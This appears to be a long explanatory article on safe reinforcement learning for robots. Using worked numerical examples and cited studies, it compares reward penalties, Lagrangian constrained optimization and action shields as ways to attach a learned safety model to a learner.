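# Reward penalty, constrained optimization or action shielding: three ways to attach a learned safety model to a reinforcement learner

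## What is a learned safety model, and where can it be attached to a learner?

A learned safety model scores how likely a state or an action is to be unsafe, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Engineers train it on labelled examples or records of past failures, then attach it to a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward. They can use the score to lower the reward (a reward penalty), require the learner to keep the score within a limit (constrained optimization), or use the score to block an action before it takes effect (a shield). Much of the research comes from robotics, where a violation, an event that is actually unsafe, is typically a fall, a collision or a spill.

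### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent is in some state of its environment, such as a robot's position and speed, and picks an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number r that measures how good that step was. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end point, such as a goal or a crash.

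The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In an example from the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps but 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

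Nobody knows the return of an action in advance, so the agent learns a value estimate, Q(s,a), of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The part of the program that holds this estimate is called a critic. Training repeatedly improves the estimate and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. A plain learner of this kind learns what to prefer only from the reward, so a danger that doesn't reduce its reward has no effect on what it learns.

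### Why people train a separate model of danger

A designer can reward a robot for lifting a block, but to include the dangers as well, the designer has to describe them in quantities that a program can compute. This is easy for collisions, which can be described by a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) covers tasks where it is harder. In one, a robot arm handles an open bag of sweets and must not spill them. In another, it may touch, push and tilt two blocks to reach a third between them, as long as neither topples. A formula for the sweets would need their positions inside a bag that the cameras cannot see into, although anyone can tell from a picture whether there are sweets on the table.

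*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same observation, that people recognise unsafe states easily but struggle to specify them beforehand. Reward misspecification is the gap between the reward as written and what its designers want. One way to narrow it is to train a safety model, which learns a rule for identifying unsafe states from labels that people supply.

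The labels can be crude. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used a yes-or-no label for each state because it is easier to provide than a graded cost. For their navigation tasks, they collected failures on purpose by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues later recorded 1,300 runs with the sweets, including 150 demonstrations that spilled them, and labelled the images by hand. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask even less of people, who watch the run and stop it when it becomes unsafe.

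### A classifier of the present and a critic of the future

The simplest safety model classifies whether the current state is already a failure, so its warning often comes too late to help. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a sequence in which a simulated arm pushed two blocks too hard. Their classifier correctly flagged only the image at step 28, when the blocks had fallen all the way over. They also trained a second model to find states from which no action can prevent the failure, and it flagged the run at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

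Walking robots have the same problem. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, point out that a scuffed foot may do no immediate harm but leave the robot unable to recover a few steps later.

A safety critic looks ahead too, but it asks about the policy the agent actually has, rather than the best one possible. It estimates the discounted probability of a future violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Both Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues define it by a recursion:

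Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

This Q estimates danger rather than return. The observed cost c is 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, the policy's action there is a′, and E is the average over what may happen next. The discount γ is separate from the reward discount. The factor (1 − c) reflects the assumption that a violation ends the episode, so nothing adds to Q after it. If γ = 1, Q is the probability that a violation will ever happen.

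Suppose a robot stands at the top of a ramp (state A) and rolls onto it (state B). From there it either tips over (state C) or reaches the floor safely, with even odds. Set γ to 0.9 and work backwards:

- At C, c = 1, so Q = 1.
- At B, c = 0, so Q = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45.
- At A, c = 0 and the next state is B for certain, so Q = 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405.

A perfect classifier of the present state would give A and B a score of 0. The critic gives a warning two steps early.

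In practice the critic is a neural network. For each recorded step, training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its score and the right-hand side of the recursion. A crash at C therefore raises the score at B first, and the score at A rises only after B's has.

The discount makes distant dangers look smaller than they are. At A the score is 0.405 but the true risk is 0.5, and the gap grows quickly as γ falls. Srinivasan and colleagues' defaults were γ = 0.7 and a limit of 0.1 on the score. At those settings, a violation certain to happen in seven steps scores 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, which is under the limit. Ju and colleagues use a window instead. Their critic predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. A longer window catches more delayed falls, but they found that it made the critic harder to train, and it could make the critic overcautious in unfamiliar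 conditions.

### False negatives, false positives and the threshold

A false negative is an unsafe state or action that the safety model scores as safe, and a false positive is a safe one that it scores as unsafe. A method that needs a yes-or-no answer also needs a threshold ε, above which a score counts as unsafe. Lowering ε gives fewer false negatives and more false positives.

In 2020 Srinivasan and colleagues showed how much the threshold ε can affect an agent's behavior. Their simulated agent could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits, or take a longer way around both. With ε = 0.05 it went around. With ε = 0.2 it took the bridge, although random noise was disturbing its movements. Changing ε therefore controlled how much risk the agent took. This worked much less well when Nakamura and colleagues tested the same type of critic on the block-lifting task in 2025.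 Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.05 cut violations only from 28% to 22% of runs, while the share of runs in which the arm caused no accident but never lifted the block rose from 4% to 70%.

How steep the trade-off is depends on what information the safety model receives. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a ball rolling through a simulated maze with one randomly placed block. The safety model takes its input from an encoder, a network that compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers. They compared an encoder trained only to predict how the scene develops with one trained on safety labels. For each, they set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of known unsafe actions to keep the chance of accepting a new unsafe action below a chosen level. The last two columns give the share of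 safe actions that the safety model refused.

| Allowed chance of accepting an unsafe action | Encoder trained for prediction | Encoder trained on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The prediction encoder's output did not include the block, although the block was visible in the camera images. Mootz and colleagues checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The safety model that used this encoder's output gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, an error that no choice of threshold can fix.

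At the 2% setting, this safety model accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, about as intended, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. The safety model behind the safety encoder accepted 2.9% of those actions. A low overall rate of false negatives can therefore hide a much higher rate for one kind of hazard. These results come from a single maze and a single prediction model, so the sizes may not carry over to other settings.

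### Why the data shift as the learner changes

Unlike most classifiers, a safety model attached to a learner may be applied to data unlike its training data, because the learner's policy determines which states come up, and that policy keeps changing.

The resulting errors can make the critic's estimates too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2020 Srinivasan and colleagues worried about pessimism. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so in the old records a reckless step often follows a careful one, and the critic scores the careful step as dangerous. To counter this, they trained the critic on a smaller store of recent episodes.

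Ju and colleagues raise the opposite concern. As the policy improves, failures become rare, so the critic trains almost entirely on safe samples. It becomes worse at recognising failures it used to detect, and false negatives increase. To prevent this, they keep unsafe samples in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. This conflicts with the earlier remedy of discarding old data, because it retains old unsafe samples.

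A shield shifts the data as well. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, note that their statistical guarantee assumes that the runs in use resemble the calibration runs, which can fail if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) reports that stricter thresholds did not steadily reduce violations, although they were expected to. Chance may be part of the explanation, since there were only 50 trials. The stricter threshold may also have taken the backup controller into states that were not in its training data, where its outputs became unpredictable.

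Even the figures in the table above come from random pushes on the ball. Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended their guarantee to the actions a planner proposes, which are the ones that matter in practice. They leave that to future work.

### Three places in one training loop

A training loop with a safety model in it runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s, and the policy proposes an action a.
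2. The action goes to the environment. A shield works at this point: it removes, replaces or reweights the action first.
3. The environment returns a new state and a reward r. A reward penalty works at this point: the learner receives r − λq in place of r, where q is the safety score and λ a weight that the designer fixed in advance.
4. The learner updates its policy to increase its objective. Constrained optimization works at this point: the objective becomes the highest return for which the expected cost stays at or below a limit d, and the weight on cost rises or falls during training to hold it there.
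5. The safety model trains on the new data, unless its designers have frozen it.

Of the three methods, only a shield can stop an action, while a penalty or a constraint changes what the agent learns from it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual constrained set-up, in which the environment sends a cost signal alongside the reward. That cost may be an observed violation, which is known only after it happens, or the safety model's score, which can come before any harm but may be wrong.

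Definitions of success also differ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes limits on the total cost of an episode from limits that must hold at every step. It also distinguishes safety during training from safety after training has converged. A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

The same critic can serve in all of these places. Thananjeyan and colleagues pre-trained a safety critic on recorded failures and gave it to several learners. One learner subtracted the critic's score from its reward, another had a limit on the score in its objective, and a third handed control to a separate recovery policy whenever the score was too high. The first method partly overlaps with constrained optimization, because the weight on the subtracted score was adjusted automatically during training.

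### Two routes

The lava bridge reduces to a small example with made-up numbers. A delivery robot can take either of two routes to the same address:

| Route | Return | Accident risk | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The reward does not account for accidents, so the short route returns 10 whether or not the robot has one. In this example, the safety model's score equals the true risk on both routes. A learner without a safety model settles on the short route because the other route returns only 6, and it has an accident on three trips in ten.

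## What happens when the safety score is subtracted from the reward?

A reward penalty makes dangerous actions less rewarding. If the penalty is large enough, the learner stops choosing them, but if it is too small, the learner may carry on exactly as before. The rule is

r′ = r − λq(s,a)

with the safety score q and the fixed weight λ as before. The rest of the learner's algorithm stays the same.

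### One update, step by step

The delivery robot from the earlier example has settled on the short route. Its value estimates are 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one, and each trip counts as a single step. The designer now adds a penalty with λ = 20.

1. The robot takes the short route and earns r = 10.
2. The safety model scores the route at 0.30, so the learner receives r′ = 10 − 20 × 0.30 = 4.
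3. The learner moves its value estimate part of the way towards the new reward. If it moves a tenth of the way, the estimate falls from 10 to 9.4.
4. The policy compares 9.4 with 6 and picks the short route again.

After 11 such trips the estimate is about 5.9, and the policy switches to the long route. On average the robot has about three accidents during those 11 trips.

In a task with many steps, the effect of a penalty near the end of an episode spreads back through the value estimates one step at a time. The effect of a crash spreads through a safety critic's scores in the same way.

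### What the penalty charges for

Researchers call the amount subtracted from the reward a "penalty" whether it is based on an observed violation, a model's score for the current step, or a critic's estimate of future risk.

A penalty on observed violations subtracts λ from the reward each time a violation happens. It requires a way to detect violations but no learned safety model, so it avoids model errors. However, the learner has to cause violations to learn from them.

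A classifier that scores the current state can also penalize states that merely resemble past failures, including ones the learner has never visited. However, its errors become errors in the reward, and the penalty often comes late because the classifier's warnings do.

Subtracting a safety critic's score penalizes the agent earlier, but it can penalize the same danger at every step. On the ramp from the previous section, the critic's scores were 0.405 at the top (A), 0.45 on the slope (B) and 1 at the fall (C). Suppose the discount on reward is also 0.9. The table gives the average penalty from each state, discounted back to the top.

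| State | Chance of getting there | Discount | Charge on observed violations | Charge on the critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.405λ |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.405λ |
| C | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.405λ | 0.405λ |
| Total | | | 0.405λ | 1.215λ |

The critic's total is three times as large, although the robot can fall only once. On a longer ramp, the ratio would be higher. A weight that works for observed violations can therefore be much too strong for a critic, and it needs retuning if the critic starts to detect danger earlier.

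To count each danger only once, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and subtract λ times the critic's score from the estimated return when comparing actions. If the two discount factors are equal, a given policy has the same value under this method as it would if observed violations were penalized.

### How large should the weight be?

With the penalty, the short route is worth 10 − 0.30λ and the long route is still worth 6. The learner prefers the long route when

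10 − 0.30λ < 6, so λ > 4/0.30, or about 13.3.

At λ = 13 the short route is worth 6.1. The robot keeps taking it and has an accident on three trips in ten, as it did without a penalty. In general, to make the robot choose the safer option, λ has to exceed the extra return from the dangerous option divided by the difference between the two safety scores. If the safety model scored the short route at only 0.10, the threshold would rise to 40.

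A very large λ does no harm here as long as the scores are right, because the long route scores 0 and keeps its value of 6. False positives change this. Suppose the robot can also stay at the depot, with a return of 0 and a score of 0, and the safety model wrongly gives the long route some risk:

| Score of the long route | Values of λ at which the robot takes it |
|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | above 13.3 |
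| 0.05 | 16 to 120 |
| 0.10 | 20 to 60 |
| 0.15 | 26.7 to 40 |
| 0.20 | none |

Below each range, the robot takes the dangerous short route, and above it, the robot stays at the depot and delivers nothing. In the last row, no weight produces the behaviour the designer wants, because the robot switches directly from the short route to staying at the depot as λ rises past 33.3.

### When a finite penalty is enough

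Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that if the penalty on observed failures exceeds some finite threshold, the best policy avoids every avoidable failure and earns as much reward as any safe policy could. The proof assumes bounded rewards, an environment without randomness, and a limit on how many steps can pass between failure becoming unavoidable and the failure itself.

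Discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late, so the penalty needed grows in proportion to 1/γᵀ, where T is the delay in steps. At γ = 0.9, a delay of 7 steps roughly doubles it, and a delay of 50 steps multiplies it by about 194.

This result applies only when the designer accepts no risk. Suppose the delivery company tolerates an accident on 15% of trips. The best plan is then to use the short route half the time, for an average return of 8. No fixed λ reliably produces that plan. The robot always takes the short route when λ is below 13.3 and never takes it when λ is above 13.3. At exactly 13.3 the two routes score the same, and so does every mixture of them. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk. Jiang, Mai and colleagues avoid part of the problem by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state, which lets them penalise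 only the runs that break the limit.

Many current learners also receive a bonus for keeping their actions varied, known as entropy regularisation. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) showed that no finite penalty is exact for these learners, because they give every action, including unsafe ones, some probability. A large enough penalty makes the probability of unsafe actions arbitrarily small, and the most probable action in each state is then safe. But a larger bonus for variety requires a larger penalty, and very large penalties can make neural-network training numerically unstable. Applying the penalty earlier in the run can lower the size needed, which is an argument for learned risk scores, despite the double counting.

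### A lower bound for a learned score

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, worked out how large λ should be when the penalty comes from a learned model. Their model estimates the probability p that an action eventually leads to an unsafe state. An ordinary classifier is difficult to train for this because it is hard to confirm that an action will never lead to harm. They therefore train the classifier to distinguish actions in runs that ended unsafely from actions drawn from all runs, and convert its output F to a probability with p = F/(1 − F). The learner receives r − λp at every step, which penalizes long-run risk.

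The bound is

λ > (1 − γᴴ)(r_max − r_min) / [η · γᵀ · (1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)]

Here H is the length of a run that ends in a violation, η is a risk threshold, and T is now the number of steps before the predicted risk passes η. The derivation requires the most rewarding unsafe run to have a lower return, after penalties, than the least rewarding safe run of the same length. The unsafe run receives the maximum reward r_max at every step, no penalty for the first T steps, and a penalty of at least λη at each later step. The safe run receives the minimum reward r_min at every step and no penalty. Solving for λ gives the formula.

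To find T, Zhang and Guo assume that the predicted risk rises linearly from its starting value to 1 at the violation. A robot that walks steadily until it trips would not fit this assumption. They also assume bounded rewards and a deterministic environment.

The bound can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, η = 0.9 and a starting risk of 0, it is about 18 for a run that fails after 100 steps and about 14,900 for one that fails after 1,000. At 14,900, a false score of 0.0001 subtracts 1.49 from the reward at each step, which is more than the learner can earn in a step.

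The derivation does not allow for such errors, because it assumes that safe runs are never penalised. It also assumes that every unsafe run scores above η once it enters the dangerous stretch, so a false negative there breaks the guarantee. The bound applies to the policy that is best under the penalised reward, and does not limit violations during training. The derivation also adds up penalties over the last H − T steps, but in training the algorithm stops a run as soon as the next step's predicted risk exceeds η, so the learner rarely receives those penalties.

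In 2022 Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, training each method three times for a million steps. Theirs earned more reward with fewer violations than two methods that adjust the weight during training. It did slightly worse on two robots, and better on the other two, than a method that also learns a model of the environment's dynamics. Because their method also cuts risky runs short, and raises λ when a longer failed run raises the bound, these results don't show how much a fixed penalty would achieve alone.

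### Learners that forget their accidents

A penalty for observed violations has another weakness when the learner is a neural network. Like a safety critic, the learner can forget failures once they become rare. Its value estimates for the dangerous states may then rise again, and it may return to them.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) used a learned safety model as a longer memory of catastrophes. Their "fear model" F predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, they put the k states before it in a danger store and the episode's earlier states in a safe store. They draw half of every training batch from each store, much as Ju and colleagues later did for their safety critic.

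The learner is a deep Q-network, which updates its estimates towards a target made up of the reward and the best estimated value of the next state, s′. Lipton and colleagues subtract λF(s′) from this target. This is the penalty rule with the score taken one step later. They raise λ gradually from 0 because they found that this made training more stable.

Lipton and colleagues first tested the penalty on a simple game in which a player earns more reward higher up a hill but dies by walking off the edge. An ordinary deep Q-network learned to avoid the edge, then later started walking off it again. With k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Balancing a pole on a cart required earlier warning. With a short window, some agents kept failing because the fear model reacted only when it was too late to save the pole, so the researchers lengthened the window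 to k = 20.

The experiments on three Atari games used λ = 0.5 and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. The agents with a fear model scored higher on all three. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary network earned nothing in the time allowed, while the penalised one learned to cross. The penalty also reduced the number of deaths in Asteroids, but not in Seaquest.

Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward is lost by adding the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the original best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, the penalised policy loses at most λε in average reward. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. With the hill game's λ = 40 and the same ε, the limit rises to 0.4, and above ε = 0.025 it is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible average reward. A second theorem shows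 that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks as the training data grow.

Work on the idea continues. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes an agent that estimates fear from memories of earlier interactions.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient penalty

The weights in the fear experiments were set by hand and differed by a factor of 80. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tried to have the learner find the penalty instead. Their method penalizes observed violations, so it needs no safety model.

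One example shows why a default penalty can fail. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and the unsafe state is closer. With a penalty of 1, the best policy is to head for the unsafe state because that ends the losses sooner. Once the penalty exceeds 2, the best policy is to walk to the goal.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2023) expressed a sufficient penalty in terms of two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that any policy can take to finish. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. The penalty is at least (r_max − r_min) × D/C, so long tasks and unpredictable environments need larger penalties. The 2023 paper presented this value as the exact threshold. A later version of *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) instead gives lower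 and upper bounds on the threshold, and reports that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does so efficiently in every case.

As a shortcut, the practical algorithm records the learner's highest and lowest value estimates so far and, when a violation happens, replaces the reward with minus the difference between them. For the delivery robot these estimates might be 10 and 0, which makes the penalty 10. If the robot has an accident on the short route, it now gets this penalty instead of the delivery reward. The short route is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and the robot takes the long one.

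In 2023 the team tested the learned penalty on a grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5, and found that small ones gave unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the team made the environment more random. They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among hazards, with ten runs per method and collisions ending the episode. The learned penalty gave a far lower failure rate than a fixed penalty of 1 or either of two constrained methods with a cost limit of 0, but it earned less reward.

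The result depended on collisions ending the episode. When the robot could drive through a hazard and continue, the learned penalty still reduced violations, but the robot struggled to do its task. The theory does not cover that case. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and emphasise that it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

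### Easy to add, and easy to outweigh

The best argument for penalties is that a designer can add one to almost any existing system, because it changes only the reward the learner receives. After training, the policy runs without the safety model. This saves computation, but it leaves nothing to check the policy's actions in situations it handles badly.

The main limit is that enough extra reward outweighs any finite penalty. At λ = 20, the delivery robot's short route is worth 4 after the penalty and the long one 6. If the company later raises the reward for fast delivery so that the short route returns 13 instead of 10, its value after the penalty rises to 7 and the robot goes back to it, even though the safety model, its weight and the 0.30 accident risk haven't changed.

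The proofs avoid this problem by bounding the reward and basing the penalty on that bound, so they hold only if the reward stays within it. Even small rewards add up over a long task. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 100, so a one-off penalty of 50 would not deter a learner from a violation that gave it access to those rewards.

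## What changes when the safety score becomes a constraint?

With a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable level of danger, and training searches for the weight λ that keeps the learner within it. A designer who fixes λ as a penalty finds out only after training how much danger remains. The delivery company's penalty of 20 stopped working when the reward for speed went up. If the company had set a limit on the accident rate instead, training would have raised λ as well.

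### From a limit to a Lagrangian

The formal name for a reinforcement learning problem, with its states, actions and rewards, is a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. With one cost, each policy π has an expected return, J_R(π), and an expected cost, discounted in the same way:

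J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The task is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. For now, let c indicate an observed violation, with a value of 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise.

The standard way to solve this combines return and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The problem can be treated as a game in which one player picks the policy to maximize L, and a second player then picks λ to minimize it. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and the second player can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the second player can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J_R. The first player therefore does best by choosing the policy with the highest return among those within the limit, so taking the maximum over π of the minimum of L over λ is equivalent to solving the original problem.

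If λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, and the rest of L is the expected discounted sum of r − λc, so constrained optimization is a reward penalty. The difference is that the designer specifies d and the training algorithm sets λ. The designer can state d in units that mean something outside the training program. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, d is the average power a vehicle may draw.

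### Two alternating updates

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Hold λ still and improve the policy on r − λc.
3. Estimate J_C, either from the recorded episodes or from a learned model.
4. Hold the policy still and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.
5. Go back to step 1.

The maximum with 0 in step 4 stops λ from becoming negative, which would reward the learner for accidents.

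Suppose the delivery company sets d = 0.03, which allows an accident on 3% of trips. Let η = 1, start λ at 0, and assume the robot switches to the better route as soon as λ makes it better. On the short route, the accident rate is 0.27 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.27 per round and passes 13.3 after 50 rounds. The robot then takes the long route, where the accident rate is 0.03 below the limit, and λ falls by 0.03 per round until the short route is better again. From then on, the robot alternates between one round on the short route and nine on the long one.

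If the company now raises the return of the short route from 10 to 13, λ rises to about 23.3 and the robot eventually goes back to taking the short route in one round out of ten, which brings the accident rate back to 3%. This correction happens only during training, because afterward nothing adjusts λ or the policy.

A limit of zero behaves differently. Cost can't be negative, so J_C − d can't be either, and λ can rise but never fall.

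### What a limit of 3% permits

We can solve for the best policy directly. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction p of trips, its return is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and its accident rate is 0.30p. To stay within the limit, 0.30p must be at most 0.03, so p can be at most 0.10. The best policy therefore takes the short route on 10% of trips, for a return of 6.4 and a true accident rate of 3%. The multiplier at this solution is 13.3, which means that raising the limit by 0.01 would add about 0.133 to the return.

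Over 10,000 trips, this policy takes the short route about 1,000 times and has about 300 accidents. Each short trip carries a 30% risk, ten times the limit, but the long trips bring the average down to 3%. A limit on expected cost permits this because it applies only to the average risk across trips.

For some tasks that is the wrong requirement. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. The method treats d as a budget for each run and adds what remains of it to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs down. Once the budget is gone, the method replaces the reward with a large penalty. In the delivery example, one accident counts as 1 and would exceed a budget of 0.03, so with a large enough penalty the robot would always take the long route and earn 6.

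The limit d must also be on the same scale as the cost estimate it is compared with. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, but its cost critic, the network that estimates future cost, applies a discount, so the limit has to be converted to a discounted total. Suppose the limit is 25 over 1,000 steps and the cost is spread evenly. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about 2.5, and a designer who compared the critic's output with 25 would allow ten times the intended cost.

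If the cost is a safety critic's score, the limit d is even harder to interpret, because summing the scores counts the same danger several times, as on the ramp.

### Reward constrained policy optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, turned the alternating updates into an algorithm for neural networks. They wanted to handle limits on quantities such as average torque, which don't follow the recursion that a critic needs. They therefore used a discounted sum of per-step costs to guide the policy, and kept the original quantity for setting λ:

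1. The agent acts, and the program records the reward r and observed cost c at each step.
2. A critic learns the value of the penalised reward r − λc.
3. The policy shifts towards actions that this critic values more highly.
4. λ moves up or down according to the constraint as measured over completed episodes.

The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so that each adapts while the slower ones are almost fixed. The critic uses λ to combine reward and cost in one number, so its estimates become out of date when λ changes. The underwater vehicle's controller instead has separate critics for reward and cost, and combines their estimates using the current λ.

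Tessler and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to a policy within the limit, assuming that every local minimum of the discounted cost is within the limit. This assumption is plausible for a torque limit, which a robot can always meet by applying no torque. It may fail in a crowded corridor, where a robot might reach a policy from which every small change causes more collisions, although a very different policy would cause few.

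In a 2018 experiment, six simulated robots had to move with average torque below 25% of the maximum. The experiment compared fixed values of the penalty weight, λ, with an algorithm that adapts it. No single fixed weight suited all the robots. At λ = 0.1, the swimming robot still exceeded the limit, at 32.8% torque, while the simulated cheetah used 13.9% and earned a reward of −0.4. With an adaptive λ, the cheetah earned 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit. Two of the other five robots also went slightly over. The adaptive λ could also reduce the reward. One two-legged walker met the limit without any penalty and earned 3,364, but with the adaptive λ it earned 592 at 25.2% torque.

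ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeated the cheetah experiment with λ learning faster than the policy, which breaks an assumption of the proof. The cheetah still learned to walk within its torque limit, so the assumption may be stricter than necessary in practice, though the experiment tested only one robot.

### Constrained policy optimization

In the alternating scheme, λ remembers past violations, and the policy may exceed the limit while λ catches up. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to satisfy the constraint, at least approximately. Their method calculates a new multiplier at each update:

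1. Run the current policy π and estimate its expected cost J_C(π).
2. Use learned value estimates to calculate two advantages for each action. The reward advantage is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average action in that state, and the cost advantage A_C is how much more cost.
3. Predict the expected cost of a new policy as J_C(π) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ), where the average is over the states that π visits and the actions that the new policy would take.
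4. Find the policy with the highest average reward advantage whose predicted cost is at most d. It must also stay within a trust region, a limit on how far the action probabilities may move in one update. The multiplier comes out of this calculation.
5. Test the proposed update on the recorded data, and shrink it until the estimated cost is acceptable.
6. If no update in the trust region can satisfy the constraint, ignore reward and take a step that only lowers cost.

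The prediction in step 3 ignores the fact that a new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues bounded the resulting error:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the second term is about 5,630 × ε_C. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_C is below about 0.035. The bound also assumes exact advantages, while the algorithm estimates them with a learned cost critic.

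To leave a margin for these errors, the researchers added a learned safety model that predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, 5 or 20 depending on the robot. The algorithm adds this probability to the observed cost. In their 2017 experiments, this addition almost completely made up for the approximation errors. They also tried fixed penalties on a four-legged robot that earned reward by running in a circle but had to stay in a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very large costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Constrained policy optimization found a workable balance between reward and cost without needing a tuned penalty weight.

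Constrained policy optimization kept closer to the limit than an alternating method did, but later tests were less favourable to it. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots and tasks, found that methods with an adaptive multiplier were generally the safest. Methods based on constrained policy optimization kept more of the reward but had trouble learning safe behaviour on complex tasks.

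### Why duality does not settle the matter

The alternating updates look for the λ at which the best achievable Lagrangian is lowest. This reverses the order of the two players, since the policy now responds to λ. Let g(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ. For the robot with d = 0.03,

g(λ) = max(10 − 0.30λ, 6) + 0.03λ

The minimum of g is 6.4, at λ = 13.3. This equals the best return within the limit, so reversing the order does not change the value here. In general, g is never below the best constrained return, and the difference between its minimum and that return is called the duality gap.

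Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies and any weighting, there is a third policy whose return and cost are the weighted averages of theirs, just as the robot can divide its trips between two routes. A limit of zero fails the second condition because no policy can have a negative cost.

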